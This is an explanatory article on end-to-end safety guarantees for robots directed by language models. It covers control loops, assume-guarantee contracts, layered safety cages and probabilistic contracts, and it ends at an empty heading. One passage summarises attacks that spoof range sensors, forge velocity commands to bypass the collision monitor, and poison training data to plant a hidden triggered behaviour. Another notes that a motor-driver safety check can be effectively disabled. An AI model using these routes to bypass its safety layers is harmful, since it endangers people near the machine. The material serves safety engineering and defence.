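# End-to-end safety guarantees for AI-driven control systems, from software to silicon

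## What an end-to-end safety guarantee claims

In a cyber-physical system, such as a drone, insulin pump or warehouse robot, computers sense and act on a physical process in a continuing loop. An end-to-end safety guarantee is a claim that the whole system, from the instruction a person gives to the resulting motion, stays out of a stated set of harmful states, given stated assumptions. For example, an engineer could try to prove that a robot never touches a person while moving faster than 0.25 metres per second, provided the floor is dry and the laser scanner works. "This robot is safe" is not such a guarantee, because it specifies neither the harmful states nor the assumptions.

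### The control loop

Cruise control in a car shows the basic mechanism. A sensor measures the speed, a controller compares it with the speed the driver chose and computes a correction, and an actuator (here the throttle) applies the correction. The cycle then repeats. Control engineers call the physical process under control the plant, which here includes the car and the slope and wind acting on it. The controller needs no information about the slope, because a hill shows up as a loss of speed and the loop corrects for it. But if the speed sensor reads ten percent low, the loop can't detect the error, and the controller will hold the car steadily above the chosen speed.

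Robots contain several of these loops, with fast ones inside slower ones. The German Aerospace Center's *Controlling Light-Weight Robotics* reports that in the center's robot arms, a loop that regulates motor current 20,000 times a second runs inside one that regulates the joint 3,000 times a second. A large language model takes far longer than either loop's cycle to produce an answer, so designers usually use it to set goals at the top level and leave the fast loops to conventional software and electronics.

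### From a sentence to a motor current

In *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP*, Lee, Park and Kim (2026) simulated a wheeled robot in a warehouse with two rooms, shelves and fire extinguishers. They gave the robot the instruction "Fire detected nearby. Navigate to the tool used for it."

The language model belongs to the semantic reasoning layer, which interprets goals and situations and proposes actions. On an earlier tour of the building, it had processed camera images and written a record for each stopping point, with a description, the equipment in view, and the robot's position and heading. Given the fire instruction, the model searched these records for an extinguisher and returned the stored pose, which consists of two coordinates and an angle. The pose marks where the robot stood when its camera photographed the extinguisher, so the goal is approximate.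 The layers below receive only this pose and no information about a fire.

The two models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each chose correctly in all 30 trials. When told to "go to the smallest room", Claude failed in 4 of 30 trials and GPT-5.5 in 2, sometimes because the model mistook a corridor for a room.

The execution layer checks and schedules proposed actions, then turns them into commands for the machine. Lee and colleagues used Nav2, an open-source navigation package. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes a planner that searches a grid map of free, occupied and unknown cells for a path to the goal, and a controller that repeatedly computes the velocity needed to follow the path and avoid nearby obstacles. The velocity consists of a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. On a physical robot with two driven wheels, a component such as ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller* converts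 this velocity into wheel speeds. For wheels of radius r set a distance L apart, the right wheel must turn at (v + ωL/2)/r and the left at (v − ωL/2)/r.

The next layer is the hardware, which includes processors, circuits, sensors and actuators. ODrive Robotics' *Controller* manual describes a motor driver in which one loop subtracts the measured wheel speed from the commanded speed and converts the difference into a demand for current. An inner loop compares that demand with the measured current and sets the voltage. The current produces torque, which turns the wheel against the floor and moves the robot, and the sensors then register a changed scene.

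Each layer can promise something, but only on conditions that it cannot secure by itself.

| Layer | What it can promise | Needed from above | Needed from below | Needed from the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic reasoning | A usable goal, with a measured success rate on tasks like those tested | An instruction that expresses what the person wants | Maps, camera images and position reports that match the building | The extinguisher is still where the camera saw it |
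| Execution | Speeds within set limits; a stop when commands cease or an obstacle comes close | A goal that is worth reaching | Correct and punctual sensor data; wheels that turn as commanded; a processor that runs the program as written | Obstacles the sensors can detect; a floor with enough grip |
| Hardware | Wheel speed close to the command; shutdown on certain faults | Commands in the right units and at the right time | Sound components, wiring and power | Loads and temperatures within the design range |

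Some of these conditions depend on a single number in a settings file. According to the ros2_control documentation, a wrong wheel radius makes the robot move faster or slower than expected. If the file gives a radius of 0.10 metres but the actual radius is 0.11, a robot limited to 1 metre per second can travel at 1.1. A speed estimate calculated from wheel rotation and the same wrong radius hides the error. The speed limits are also unset by default, and the automatic stop comes only after half a second without a command. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers half a metre in that time.

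A joint's actual velocity can differ from the commanded one because of friction, play in the gears, changing load, sensor noise and delay, among other causes (Xiang, 2025, *lecture 17 motion control*). Feedback corrects much of this difference if it is accurate, but a wheel encoder, the sensor that measures rotation, can slip on its shaft. ODrive Robotics' manual describes a check for that case, which compares the mechanical power the driver commands with the electrical power it sends to the motor and cuts the drive when the two diverge too far. The manual also explains how to raise the thresholds until the check is effectively off.

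Nav2's *Collision Monitor* is an independent check that takes sensor data directly, bypassing the map and the planner, and slows or stops the robot when obstacle points appear inside a zone around it. It processes a laser scan of 360 points in about 5 milliseconds. But its developers state that, because it runs as a program on an ordinary processor, it provides no hard real-time safety certification, meaning no certified assurance that the stop happens in time.

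### Safety properties and contracts

In computer science, a safety property states that something bad never happens, such as "the robot never hits a shelf." A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as "the robot reaches the extinguisher." One recorded collision permanently refutes the safety property, but the liveness property may still hold if the robot has not yet arrived.

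A system can satisfy a safety guarantee without doing what the user needs. A robot that is switched off satisfies nearly every safety property anyone would write for it. So does a robot that drives smoothly to the wrong room without touching anything. Going to the wrong room could be harmful during a fire, but a guarantee rules it out only if someone listed it as a bad state.

Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts to build a guarantee for the whole machine out of its parts. Each contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component's behavior, which holds if the assumption does. For example, the motor driver's guarantee might be that the wheel speed settles within two percent of the command, assuming that the encoder stays fixed to the shaft and the load stays below a given torque. Engineers combine contracts using a formal composition rule,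 which roughly requires that something else in the system or the world satisfy each component's assumptions.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want such contracts at every boundary between a learned component and a conventional one. For example, a perception system that reports "pedestrian" should also state the position, the coordinate system, how long the observation stays valid and how uncertain it is, and it should be able to report "unknown". They add that a contract for a learned component only documents what engineers expect of it. Evidence that the component meets those expectations has to come from elsewhere.

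### Three meanings of "guarantee"

The word covers three kinds of claim, and they fail in different ways.

The strictest kind of guarantee is a theorem about a model. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at speed v, can brake at a rate b, and may react up to T seconds late. It needs a distance of at most vT + v²/(2b) to stop. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of half a second, that is 1 metre. We can prove that a robot ordered to brake at least that far from the wall will not hit it. The proof is about a model in which the brakes always deliver b and the wall does not move. On an oily floor, a real robot may brake more slowly and hit the wall, even though the theorem is still true. Zheng and colleagues describe the same gap between model and reality in machines with learned perception, where all later reasoning can be formally correct even though the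 software's description of the scene omits a pedestrian.

A bound on a probability allows for failure but limits how often it happens. In the extinguisher task, 30 out of 30 trials succeeded. If the trials were independent and future tasks resembled them, this result would support, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 9.5 percent. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand by the same method would take roughly 3,000 trials without a failure. All 30 trials used the same simulated warehouse and the same wording, so even the 9.5 percent bound does not apply to another building.

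An argued case, which engineers call a safety case or assurance case, is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular use. People judge it, as they would an audit. It can cite theorems, test results, operating records and expert opinion, and Zheng and colleagues argue that such evidence should never be combined into a single confidence score. This is the loosest of the three forms, but the only one that can address whether the floor will actually be dry.

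In practice, end-to-end claims tend to combine the three, for instance a theorem about braking, a bound on how often the scanner misses an obstacle, and an argument for everything else. Because part of such a claim rests on argument, the whole is an argued case, however rigorous the theorem.

### The case for layering

Language models already write plans for physical machines, but they are better at planning than at avoiding harm. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 models on tasks where the context implies a danger that nobody points out. In one task, the model is told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the drawer keeps it from the child. A program checked every plan against fixed logical conditions.

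The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4 percent of tasks but produced a dangerous one on about 28 percent. The safest model, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, triggered a danger in nearly one in five of its workable plans. Stronger models have since replaced these, and the percentages have probably changed. The more durable finding is that, across the 18 open models, planning success ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent while the rate of avoiding danger stayed between 38 and 57 percent. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) notes that most planners built on language models will generate a plan for any command, even an unsafe one, with no safety check before execution.

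Supporters of layering think verifying the model itself is out of reach for now, because the models are very large and it is hard even to define correct behaviour for open-ended tasks. Their output also varies. Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at Keysight Technologies, told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering in *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* that he often gets different outputs from the same prompt. He called for a strong fallback and for rules that apply while the machine is running.

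Zheng and colleagues make the general case by separating capability from authority. The learned model provides the capability to interpret the scene and propose actions, but authority to move the machine depends on smaller components that engineers can verify. A monitor checks whether the conditions for trusting the model still hold. If they do not, a simple, well-understood fallback controller takes over and brakes, hovers or aborts. The fallback can be much less capable than the model because it only has to keep the machine out of harmful states.

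In *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the learned planner but "augment[ing] and cag[ing]" it. A layer beneath the planner represents the surroundings as a signed distance field, which gives the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface, and uses it to generate paths the robot can execute. They tested the system on real humanoid and four-legged robots. In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose moving some of the constraints into programmable chips, but so far this is only a design.

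The effort of proof depends on the size of the cage, and a developer can swap in a new model without redoing the proof, provided the cage does not rely on assumptions about the old one. However, a cage stops only what someone has expressed as a rule. A distance field is well suited to keeping a robot off a table, but it holds no information about whether a child can reach the knife lying there. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that even "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context. Layering therefore looks strongest against collisions, excessive speed and excessive force, and much weaker against harms that depend on what a situation means.

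### Where the layers leak

The three-layer division is one choice among several. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI (learned systems that act through a physical body), uses four layers: physical interaction; system software and middleware, the messaging software that connects a robot's programs; algorithms and decisions; and cloud services and data. The survey describes this scheme as "an analytical reference, not the only decomposition". It puts the language model and the motion planner, which the three-layer view separates, in the same layer. It also includes training data and remote software updates, which the three-layer view leaves out. That omission matters because a guarantee that follows a command from sentence to motor can miss an update that replaced the planner.

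Feng and colleagues' main observation is that problems seldom stay in the layer where they begin. They trace three attacks across layers. In the first, an attacker fires laser pulses into a robot's range sensor, the perception software registers an obstacle that does not exist, and the robot brakes hard. The second starts in the middleware, where an unauthorised program joins the robot's message network and sends a false velocity command that drives an actuator beyond its safe range. In the third, poisoned training data gives the model a hidden behaviour that a particular scene triggers long afterwards.

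The false velocity command is the hardest case for the layered argument. On the warehouse robot, a forged message sent straight to the wheel controller would bypass the language model, the planner and the Collision Monitor, so all three could work perfectly and still not stop it. A veto protects only against commands that pass through its enforcement point, the place in the command path where it takes effect.

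These failures can happen without an attacker. An unlucky reflection can produce the same phantom obstacle as a laser, and Feng and colleagues also cite work in which small delays in perception, planning or control made a machine deviate without activating its fail-safe mechanisms. They rank a "broken semantic, temporal, or physical contract between modules" as the main risk, above a weak module. For example, two well-formed messages can describe different moments, so that the software acts on a scene that never existed. The survey assembles these chains of failure from published experiments as illustrations. They show that machines can fail in these ways, but not how often machines in service do.

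## Why correct parts can make an unsafe system

A set of contracts is useful only if engineers can combine them into one statement about the whole machine. The usual rule covers two components, A and B, each of which is the other's environment. The engineer proves that A delivers a property p if its environment delivers q, and that B delivers q if its environment delivers p. Together, A and B should then deliver both. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) gives the rule in this form and adds that it holds only "under various technical conditions". The conditions are needed because the argument is circular, as each component's guarantee depends on the other's.

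### When circular reasoning works

*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives about the smallest case in which the naive rule fails. Suppose two components have no restrictions on their behaviour, and p and q both mean "the robot stays below 1 metre per second". Each component satisfies its contract because the contract only requires the robot to stay below that speed if it stays below that speed. The rule then implies that the robot stays below 1 metre per second, although nothing in the system limits its speed.

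*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives a more instructive example. Two programs run side by side, sharing variables c and d that both start at 0. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other copies c into d. The first guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they do keep both variables at 0. The first also guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d eventually does, and the second again guarantees the reverse. These guarantees are just as correct, but the conclusion that both variables eventually become 1 is false, because neither program ever writes the first 1.

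The reasoning works for "always 0" by induction over time steps. Both variables start at 0. If both have been 0 up to some step, each program can only copy a 0 at the next one, so neither can be the first to violate the property. This induction doesn't work for "eventually 1" because it is a liveness property, which is not violated at any particular step, so there is no first violation to rule out.

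The induction also requires the contract to mean more than a plain "if". Suppose a robot's speed controller guarantees a speed below 1 metre per second if the position reports are accurate, and the localisation software guarantees accurate reports if the robot stays below that speed. If both fail together, both contracts still hold as plain implications, because each assumption is false. Abadi and Lamport's remedy, explained in a later note on the paper, is to require each guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than its assumption. A component then breaks its contract if it fails before the other or at the same step.

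An end-to-end safety guarantee is a safety property, so the restriction to safety properties matters less here than it might elsewhere. But engineers have to put deadlines on the guarantees between components. For example, a circular argument can assume that the planner replies within half a second, because a clock can show when that fails, but it can't assume only that the planner eventually replies.

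### Two processors that check each other

Even with a sound rule, someone has to find the right assumptions. Rushby demonstrates one way to do this on a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor sends the input to two identical processors, which perform the same calculation, and a checker compares the results. If the results agree, the checker passes one on. If they differ, it raises a fault flag, the pair shuts down, and some higher-level mechanism takes over.

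The obvious weakness is that both processors could fail and produce the same wrong answer. Rushby looked for others using infinite bounded model checking, which automatically searches for a sequence of steps that violates a stated claim and can handle variables with infinitely many possible values. The claim was that whenever the fault flag is down, the output equals that of an ideal processor, a third copy that exists only in the analysis and never fails. In the model, both processors and the distributor could deliver wrong values. Rushby assumed a perfect checker for simplicity, but noted that a designer can also remove the checker and have the processors check each other.

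Rushby first ran the search with no assumptions, and it produced a counterexample. He added an assumption to exclude it, searched again, and repeated this until the solver could verify the claim. He ended up with four assumptions, each ruling out one way for two wrong results to match. For example, suppose the processors determine whether a robot should brake, which it should do if an obstacle is closer than 5 metres. The obstacle is at 3 metres, but both processors output "continue".

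| What goes wrong | Inputs received | Why both answer "continue" | Rushby's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both processors fail | 3 and 3 | Each miscalculates in the same way | Double fault, arguably improbable |
| The distributor sends two different wrong values | 7 and 9 | Both calculate correctly from wrong inputs | A design change removes it |
| The distributor sends one wrong value, and the processor with the right value fails | 3 and 7 | One miscalculates; the other has a wrong input | Double fault, arguably improbable |
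| The distributor sends the same wrong value to both | 7 and 7 | Both calculate correctly from the same wrong input | Left to the designer |

The distributor may be only a solder joint between two wires, but it can still send different values. Rushby explains that a poor joint adds resistance and lowers the voltage, and one processor may then read the weak signal as 1 while the other reads it as 0.

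A simpler model would have missed the case with inputs of 7 and 9. Rushby left the calculation as an uninterpreted function f, and the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Engineers using an ordinary finite-state model checker have to pick a concrete calculation, usually a trivial one such as f(x) = x + 1. Different inputs then always produce different outputs, here 8 and 10, so the checker inside the modelled system catches the error every time. Real control software often maps many inputs to one output, as the braking rule does.

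In the changed design, each processor sends the checker its input as well as its output. The checker receives 7 and 9 and raises the flag. This works only if both processors report their inputs correctly, so it does not cover the case where one of them is also faulty.

It is reasonable to call double faults improbable if the faults are independent, but one voltage spike could damage both processors. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several supposedly separate protections. Another common cause is a wrong input that reaches both processors, such as a range sensor reading of 7 metres instead of 3. Comparing the inputs would not detect this error because they match.

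The verified claim also does not guarantee that the pair gives the right answer. The ideal processor performs the same calculation as the two real ones, so a mistake in f would appear in all three and the claim would still hold. A self-checking pair can therefore protect a robot from a damaged chip, but not from a badly chosen braking threshold.

### Unintended pathways

Rushby begins his wider argument by distinguishing properties that should hold most of the time from those that must always hold. Inferring a system's behaviour from that of its parts is usually good enough for a laptop, where an occasional lock-up is acceptable. When a system violates a property that must always hold, investigators generally find an interaction among its components that nobody expected. Sometimes the components interact through a pathway the designers did not expect, as when one program overwrites another's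 memory. In other cases the designers intended the pathway but not the behaviour on it, as when a sensor sends an old reading in a valid format.

Aircraft designers use partitioning to control how a fault in one function can affect others. In older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system ran on separate computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers and networks, and partitioning is meant to protect each function as if it still had its own computer. On a processor, a minimal operating layer called a separation kernel prevents programs from writing to each other's memory or taking all the processing time. On a network, extra components limit when and how often each sender can transmit. These components can also fail, for example when radiation upsets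 a circuit, so building and verifying them is demanding.

Partitioning can secure properties of the form "no information flows from here to there". It could block the forged velocity command in Feng and colleagues' example by allowing only the collision monitor to send commands to the wheels. In Rushby's example, a filter removes secrets from data before release. Partitioning ensures that all the data go through the filter, but not that the filter removes the right things. Likewise, it can make a veto impossible to bypass, but it can't ensure that the veto's rule is a good one.

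Partitioning also leaves open the pathways that run through the plant. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides, gives the example of Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. No designer connected them, but in the crash near Paris in 2000 debris from a burst tyre led to a ruptured tank. His slides for *Modular Certification* list three ways in which one component can endanger another:

- It can supply bad data or commands to a component that has no independent backup.
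- It can interfere outside the defined interface, for instance by using up shared memory.
- It can let the equipment it controls malfunction, so that the other component can no longer do its own job safely.

Partitioning is meant to keep programs from interfering with each other outside their interfaces, but the parts they control can still affect each other physically. If a robot's arm controller lets the arm swing freely, the arm may tip the base over, even if the arm and wheel programs run on separate computers.

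The same slides on emergent misbehaviour state the problem in logical form. Engineers verify that A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When they combine all three, P fails even though each component still works as verified. Suppose A is a robot's wheeled base, B is a program that triggers braking 1 metre from a wall, and C is an arm that loads boxes. At 1 metre per second, with half a second of delay and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the base needs exactly 1 metre to stop. If the boxes double the robot's mass and the motors supply the same braking force, the braking rate halves and the robot needs 1.5 metres. The motors deliver their rated force, the program brakes on time and the arm loads the boxes correctly, but the robot hits the wall. Rushby calls such cases unanticipated interactions, or overlooked assumptions, and here the overlooked assumption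 is a limit on mass.

According to Rushby, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete airplanes, engines and propellers because its examiners have to consider how components might interact in a specific machine. The drawback, described in *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001), is that there is no established basis for approving a software component once and using it in several aircraft. Rushby's *Modular Certification Research Activities* reports that applicants were already reusing certification arguments informally and that formal guidance was on the way. He proposed extending assume-guarantee reasoning to failures, the part he labels "the hard one", so that a component's contract would also cover its behaviour when neighbouring components violate theirs.

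### Whether safety can be divided among parts

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, goes further and separates reliability from safety in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing it on its own to see how often it meets its specification. But its safety depends on what it connects to, and Leveson considers statements about the "safety of the valve" meaningless without that context. She calls safety an emergent property, one that exists only at the level of the whole system. Making every component more reliable therefore doesn't necessarily make the system safer. For example, a car whose brakes work as designed can still crash if the driver brakes too late.

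One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software interpreted sensor noise as touchdown and shut down the descent engines too early. Another is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The berth did not suit the ship, so the crew had filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The man who normally closed the doors was asleep, and the first officer, who normally stayed to check, had gone to the wheelhouse to keep to the schedule. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light. Water then spread across the undivided car deck. Leveson argues that the people responsible for ship design, harbour design, scheduling and operation each made sensible decisions given the information they had.

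The ferry accident is evidence that the danger of a failure depends on context, since a sister ship had earlier crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. It is weaker evidence that correct parts can make an unsafe system, because somebody did fail to close the doors.

Contract theorists can accept that safety is a property of the whole system and still divide the work, by stating the system property first and then deriving what each part must do. Abadi and Lamport treat this as a different task from assembling ready-made parts, with its own proof rule. Their example is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. One process changes only a, and the other changes only b. If an engineer rewrites the process for a so that it copies b first and subtracts the copy afterwards,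 the new process is incorrect on its own, because b could change between the two steps. It is still correct in the complete program, because the other process never changes b while a is larger. The proof requires only this fact about the other process, and in a larger system such a fact is much simpler than a full description of that process.

The two sides disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Leveson's method depends on placing requirements on components. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) urges engineers to move from preventing component failures to enforcing constraints on system behaviour, partly because software and autonomy have introduced new causes of loss. A contract could easily include a constraint that relates two valves in a chemical reactor. The sides differ on how much of the system anyone can write down. Leveson includes schedules,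 management and working habits in the system, and few of the factors in the ferry disaster would have appeared as variables in a formal model of the ship.

Dividing a system goal among components is also difficult when the goal can't be expressed in terms of what each component does. Rushby's slides discuss a proposal by Black and Koopman, who point out that "collision" isn't defined at the level of a car's brakes, steering or accelerator. They suggest giving each component local goals that together are equivalent to the system goal, except for some unknown remainder X, which designers should make as small as possible. Rushby thinks this underestimates how goals combine when components interact, but he also suspects that talk of emergence is "more glitter than substance". In his view, these failures result from ignorance about the requirements, the components' behaviour or their interactions,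 and engineers can reduce that ignorance.

Starting from the system property seems to resolve the logical objection, since nobody then has to infer the safety of the whole from the safety of its parts in isolation. The practical objection remains, because the derivation covers only the harms and interactions that someone included in the model.

### Computing contracts automatically

Working out local duties by hand is slow, and researchers have automated some of it. The underlying algebra is compact. Nuzzo (2024), in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, gives the combination of two contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) as

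- guarantee: G₁ ∩ G₂
- assumption: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G₁ ∪ ¬G₂

The combined system's guarantee is that both components meet their own guarantees. Its assumption is equivalent to "if both components' guarantees hold, both their assumptions hold", so the environment must meet any assumptions that the components' guarantees do not cover.

The hard part is removing the internal variables so that the combined contract mentions only what can be observed from outside. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, do this for requirements that unfold over time. GR(1) is a restricted logical format for conditions that hold at the start, always hold or keep recurring. They demonstrate the method on an emergency-braking system. A supervisor receives the obstacle distance d in metres and commands a speed u, and one second later the vehicle's speed is within 0.5 metres per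 second of u. The supervisor treats distances up to 10 metres as urgent, those above 10 and up to 15 metres as a warning, and anything beyond as clear.

When the software combined the two contracts, it produced a condition that neither contained: the road is clear only if d is at least 20. This happened because between 15 and 20 metres the supervisor may command less than 2 metres per second, which the vehicle's contract does not allow in its moving mode. Since every distance above 15 counts as clear, the new condition means that no obstacle may ever be between 15 and 20 metres away. A car approaching a parked truck cannot skip that band, because at 20 metres the supervisor can command at most 4 metres per second, and even with the tracking error the car covers no more than 4.5 metres in the next second. The combined contract is logically correct, but on an ordinary approach its assumption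 fails and it guarantees nothing. An engineer who saw this mismatch would change a threshold or one of the components. Narter and colleagues describe most of their numbers as illustrative, so the example is a good demonstration of what the calculation can expose rather than a finding about a real car.

The software can also work down from a system target, which automates the contract theorists' reply. Given the target and one existing component, an operation called the quotient derives what the missing component must do. Here the target was that the vehicle should always remain at least 1 metre short of the obstacle's measured position after the next one-second step, which limits its speed to d − 1. The vehicle may exceed its commanded speed by 0.5, so the supervisor must keep the command u at or below d − 1.5. The quotient also requires the supervisor to keep commanding forward motion when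 the road is clear, which rules out the trivial solution of never moving. Computing the quotient and the contract for the full system, which includes a third component that predicts clearance, took under a second.

The method takes much longer on larger problems. In a family of tests with true-or-false variables, eliminating two variables took 0.06 seconds, eliminating six took 27 seconds, and eliminating eight took more than ten minutes. The method also gives up some precision to stay within its format. Narter and colleagues found no unsound results in checks on thousands of random cases, but only 35 percent of the nontrivial requirements and 79 percent of the nontrivial consequences it computed were exact. The rest were conservative, with requirements stricter than necessary or consequences weaker than they could have been.

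*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) takes a numerical approach suited to physical networks. It treats the influence of neighbouring subsystems as a disturbance and computes the largest disturbance each subsystem can tolerate while meeting its own target. That tolerance becomes a limit on the neighbours' behaviour. The limit may reduce what the neighbours can tolerate, so the algorithm recalculates until the tolerances stop changing. If it stops, the contracts are correct. For two subsystems it also finds the largest possible tolerances, provided each is a single limit centred on zero, but for three or more the tolerances it finds may be smaller.

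The largest example is a direct-current power grid with five units, in which every voltage must be within 45 volts of the nominal 450 at the fifteenth time step. The computed tolerances ranged from about 25 for the most sensitive unit to 76 for the least. The method works in discrete time steps over a fixed horizon, so the contracts do not cover what happens after the last step.

Both methods start from equations or logical formulas that describe every component, but a language model that interprets camera images comes with neither. Nuzzo, whose project concerns systems with learned components, acknowledges that existing contract frameworks handle uncertainty poorly, which leaves designers with excessive safety margins or models too large to analyse. One response is to include probabilities in the contracts, and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026)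 proves a circular rule for contracts of this kind.

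## Probability bounds for machines directed by language models

Engineers can count how often a language model goes wrong, even though nobody can write equations for its behaviour. Under a probabilistic contract, a component's guarantee holds with at least a stated probability whenever its assumption does. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without experiments, proposes a safety architecture built from such contracts. Its running example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents' wellbeing and hydration, bring water if needed, and leave people alone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which must pass three layers of checks.

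### The care robot's three layers

The user layer checks the plan before the robot has observed anything, using only the instruction, the caregiver's role and the care home's policies. It assumes that the request comes from an authorised person. It guarantees that the plan sends the robot only to rooms this caregiver may send it to, handles conditional steps such as the water correctly, and breaks no policy or ethical rule. It would therefore reject a plan that left out the water, entered a room during rest hours or took the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. It also sends the layers below a list of forbidden areas and limits on speed and force.

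The operational layer estimates the state of the world from sensor data and decides whether the robot may act in the present conditions. A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions for which engineers have designed and certified it. Here the domain covers the building's layout, visibility, time of day, occupancy, institutional rules and social context. In the example, a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the layer blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. It allows the robot to use the dim corridor to Room 12 at a reduced speed. Provided the user layer's guarantee holds, the operational layer guarantees that the robot stays inside its design domain and below the speed limit.

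The functional layer runs at the speed of the control loop and has data on the robot's actual motion. It assumes that the world is inside the design domain and that the robot stays within the speed limit. It guarantees that no collisions occur, that contact forces stay below a maximum, and that any violation leads to a correction or a stop. One of its tools is a control barrier function, which changes a command as little as possible to keep the robot within a safe set of states. If a resident steps into the corridor, the layer holds the robot still. If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18 and blocked the delivery point, the layer reports this upward, and the user layer can have the plan recomputed.

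All three layers sit above the hardware. The user layer checks what the semantic reasoning layer produces, and the other two layers belong to the execution layer. A worn brake or a faulty processor appears in the architecture only as another possible cause of failure in the functional layer.

### Are three layers the minimum?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that no adequate design can have fewer than three layers, because the relevant information becomes available at different times. Someone has to authorise the plan before the robot moves, since many physical actions are irreversible. Whether Room 15 is restricted depends on what is happening in the building at the time, which the plan doesn't show. Whether the arm presses too hard depends on a motion that has not happened yet.

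The proof goes through the three ways of merging two layers:

- If one component does the user and operational checks together, it either runs before there are any sensor data or authorises the plan too late.
- If one component does the operational and functional checks, its verdict on the surroundings can change at every control step, so the controller has no fixed assumption to rely on.
- If one component does the user and functional checks, it still has to do them at different times, which the paper counts as two layers with a hidden boundary.

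The hidden-boundary reply makes the claim hard to refute, because if a single program that performs all three checks in sequence counts as three layers, no working design could be a counterexample. Bensalem and colleagues accept that certification in a single layer is logically possible. They argue that in practice auditors cannot certify each check separately if the boundaries are hidden, which is reasonable but weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

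The boundaries between the layers are also less distinct than the proof requires. The proof defines semantic safety as determined by the instruction and the policies alone, without any observation. But whether a visit disturbs a resident can depend on whether she is asleep, and in Zhang and colleagues' test, the danger of leaving a knife on a table depended on a child being nearby. The operational layer is meant to check conditions during execution as well as before it, so its result can change while the robot is moving, which was the objection to merging it with the functional layer.

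The number three comes from sorting safety into three kinds, and a different sorting would give a different number. However safety is sorted, checking a plan cannot replace checking the moving robot, so filters that inspect the language model's text are not enough on their own.

### Where facts about the world enter

The contracts form a chain only if each layer's guarantee implies the next layer's assumption. This holds by definition between the user and operational layers, because the paper sets the user layer's guarantee equal to the operational layer's assumption. But the operational layer also needs working sensors, a current map and a correctly drawn design domain, which the user layer cannot supply and the contract does not list.

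The link between the operational and functional layers has a more serious gap. The functional layer assumes that the actual world is inside the design domain, but the operational layer can check only its estimate of the world. Suppose the domain excludes wet floors and the camera misses a puddle. The operational layer approves the corridor, and the functional layer then relies on braking that isn't possible on the wet floor.

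Engineers can repair the logic by defining the operational guarantee in terms of the actual world. A missed puddle then counts as a failure of the operational layer and lowers the probability that the guarantee holds. That probability is hard to measure from the robot's own logs, which will show a dry floor, so estimating it requires an independent record of the floor's condition. The chain also assumes that the person giving commands is the caregiver, which no layer fully guarantees. The user layer checks the caregiver's permissions, but a thief with the caregiver's password would pass that check.

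Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, show how to quantify an assumption about the surroundings. They consider a machine whose controller and physics are known but whose camera-based perception is a black box. From recorded runs, they build a model that gives each perception error a range of probabilities. A model checker then computes β, an upper bound on the chance that a run violates the safety requirement. This bound holds for any probabilities within those ranges.

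Next, Peper and colleagues collect data in the place where the machine will be used and calculate the chance, 1 − γ, that the true probabilities there fall within the model's ranges. This gives a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the machine is safe with probability at least 1 − β. For example, if the model gives a 95 percent chance of a safe run and has a 90 percent chance of fitting the new building, the evidence supports an overall figure of about 0.855. They tested the method on a synthetic waypoint task and on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from altered ones. But it needs the machine's true positions in the new place as well as the machine's estimates of them, so someone still has to measure the true positions independently.

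### From three probabilities to one

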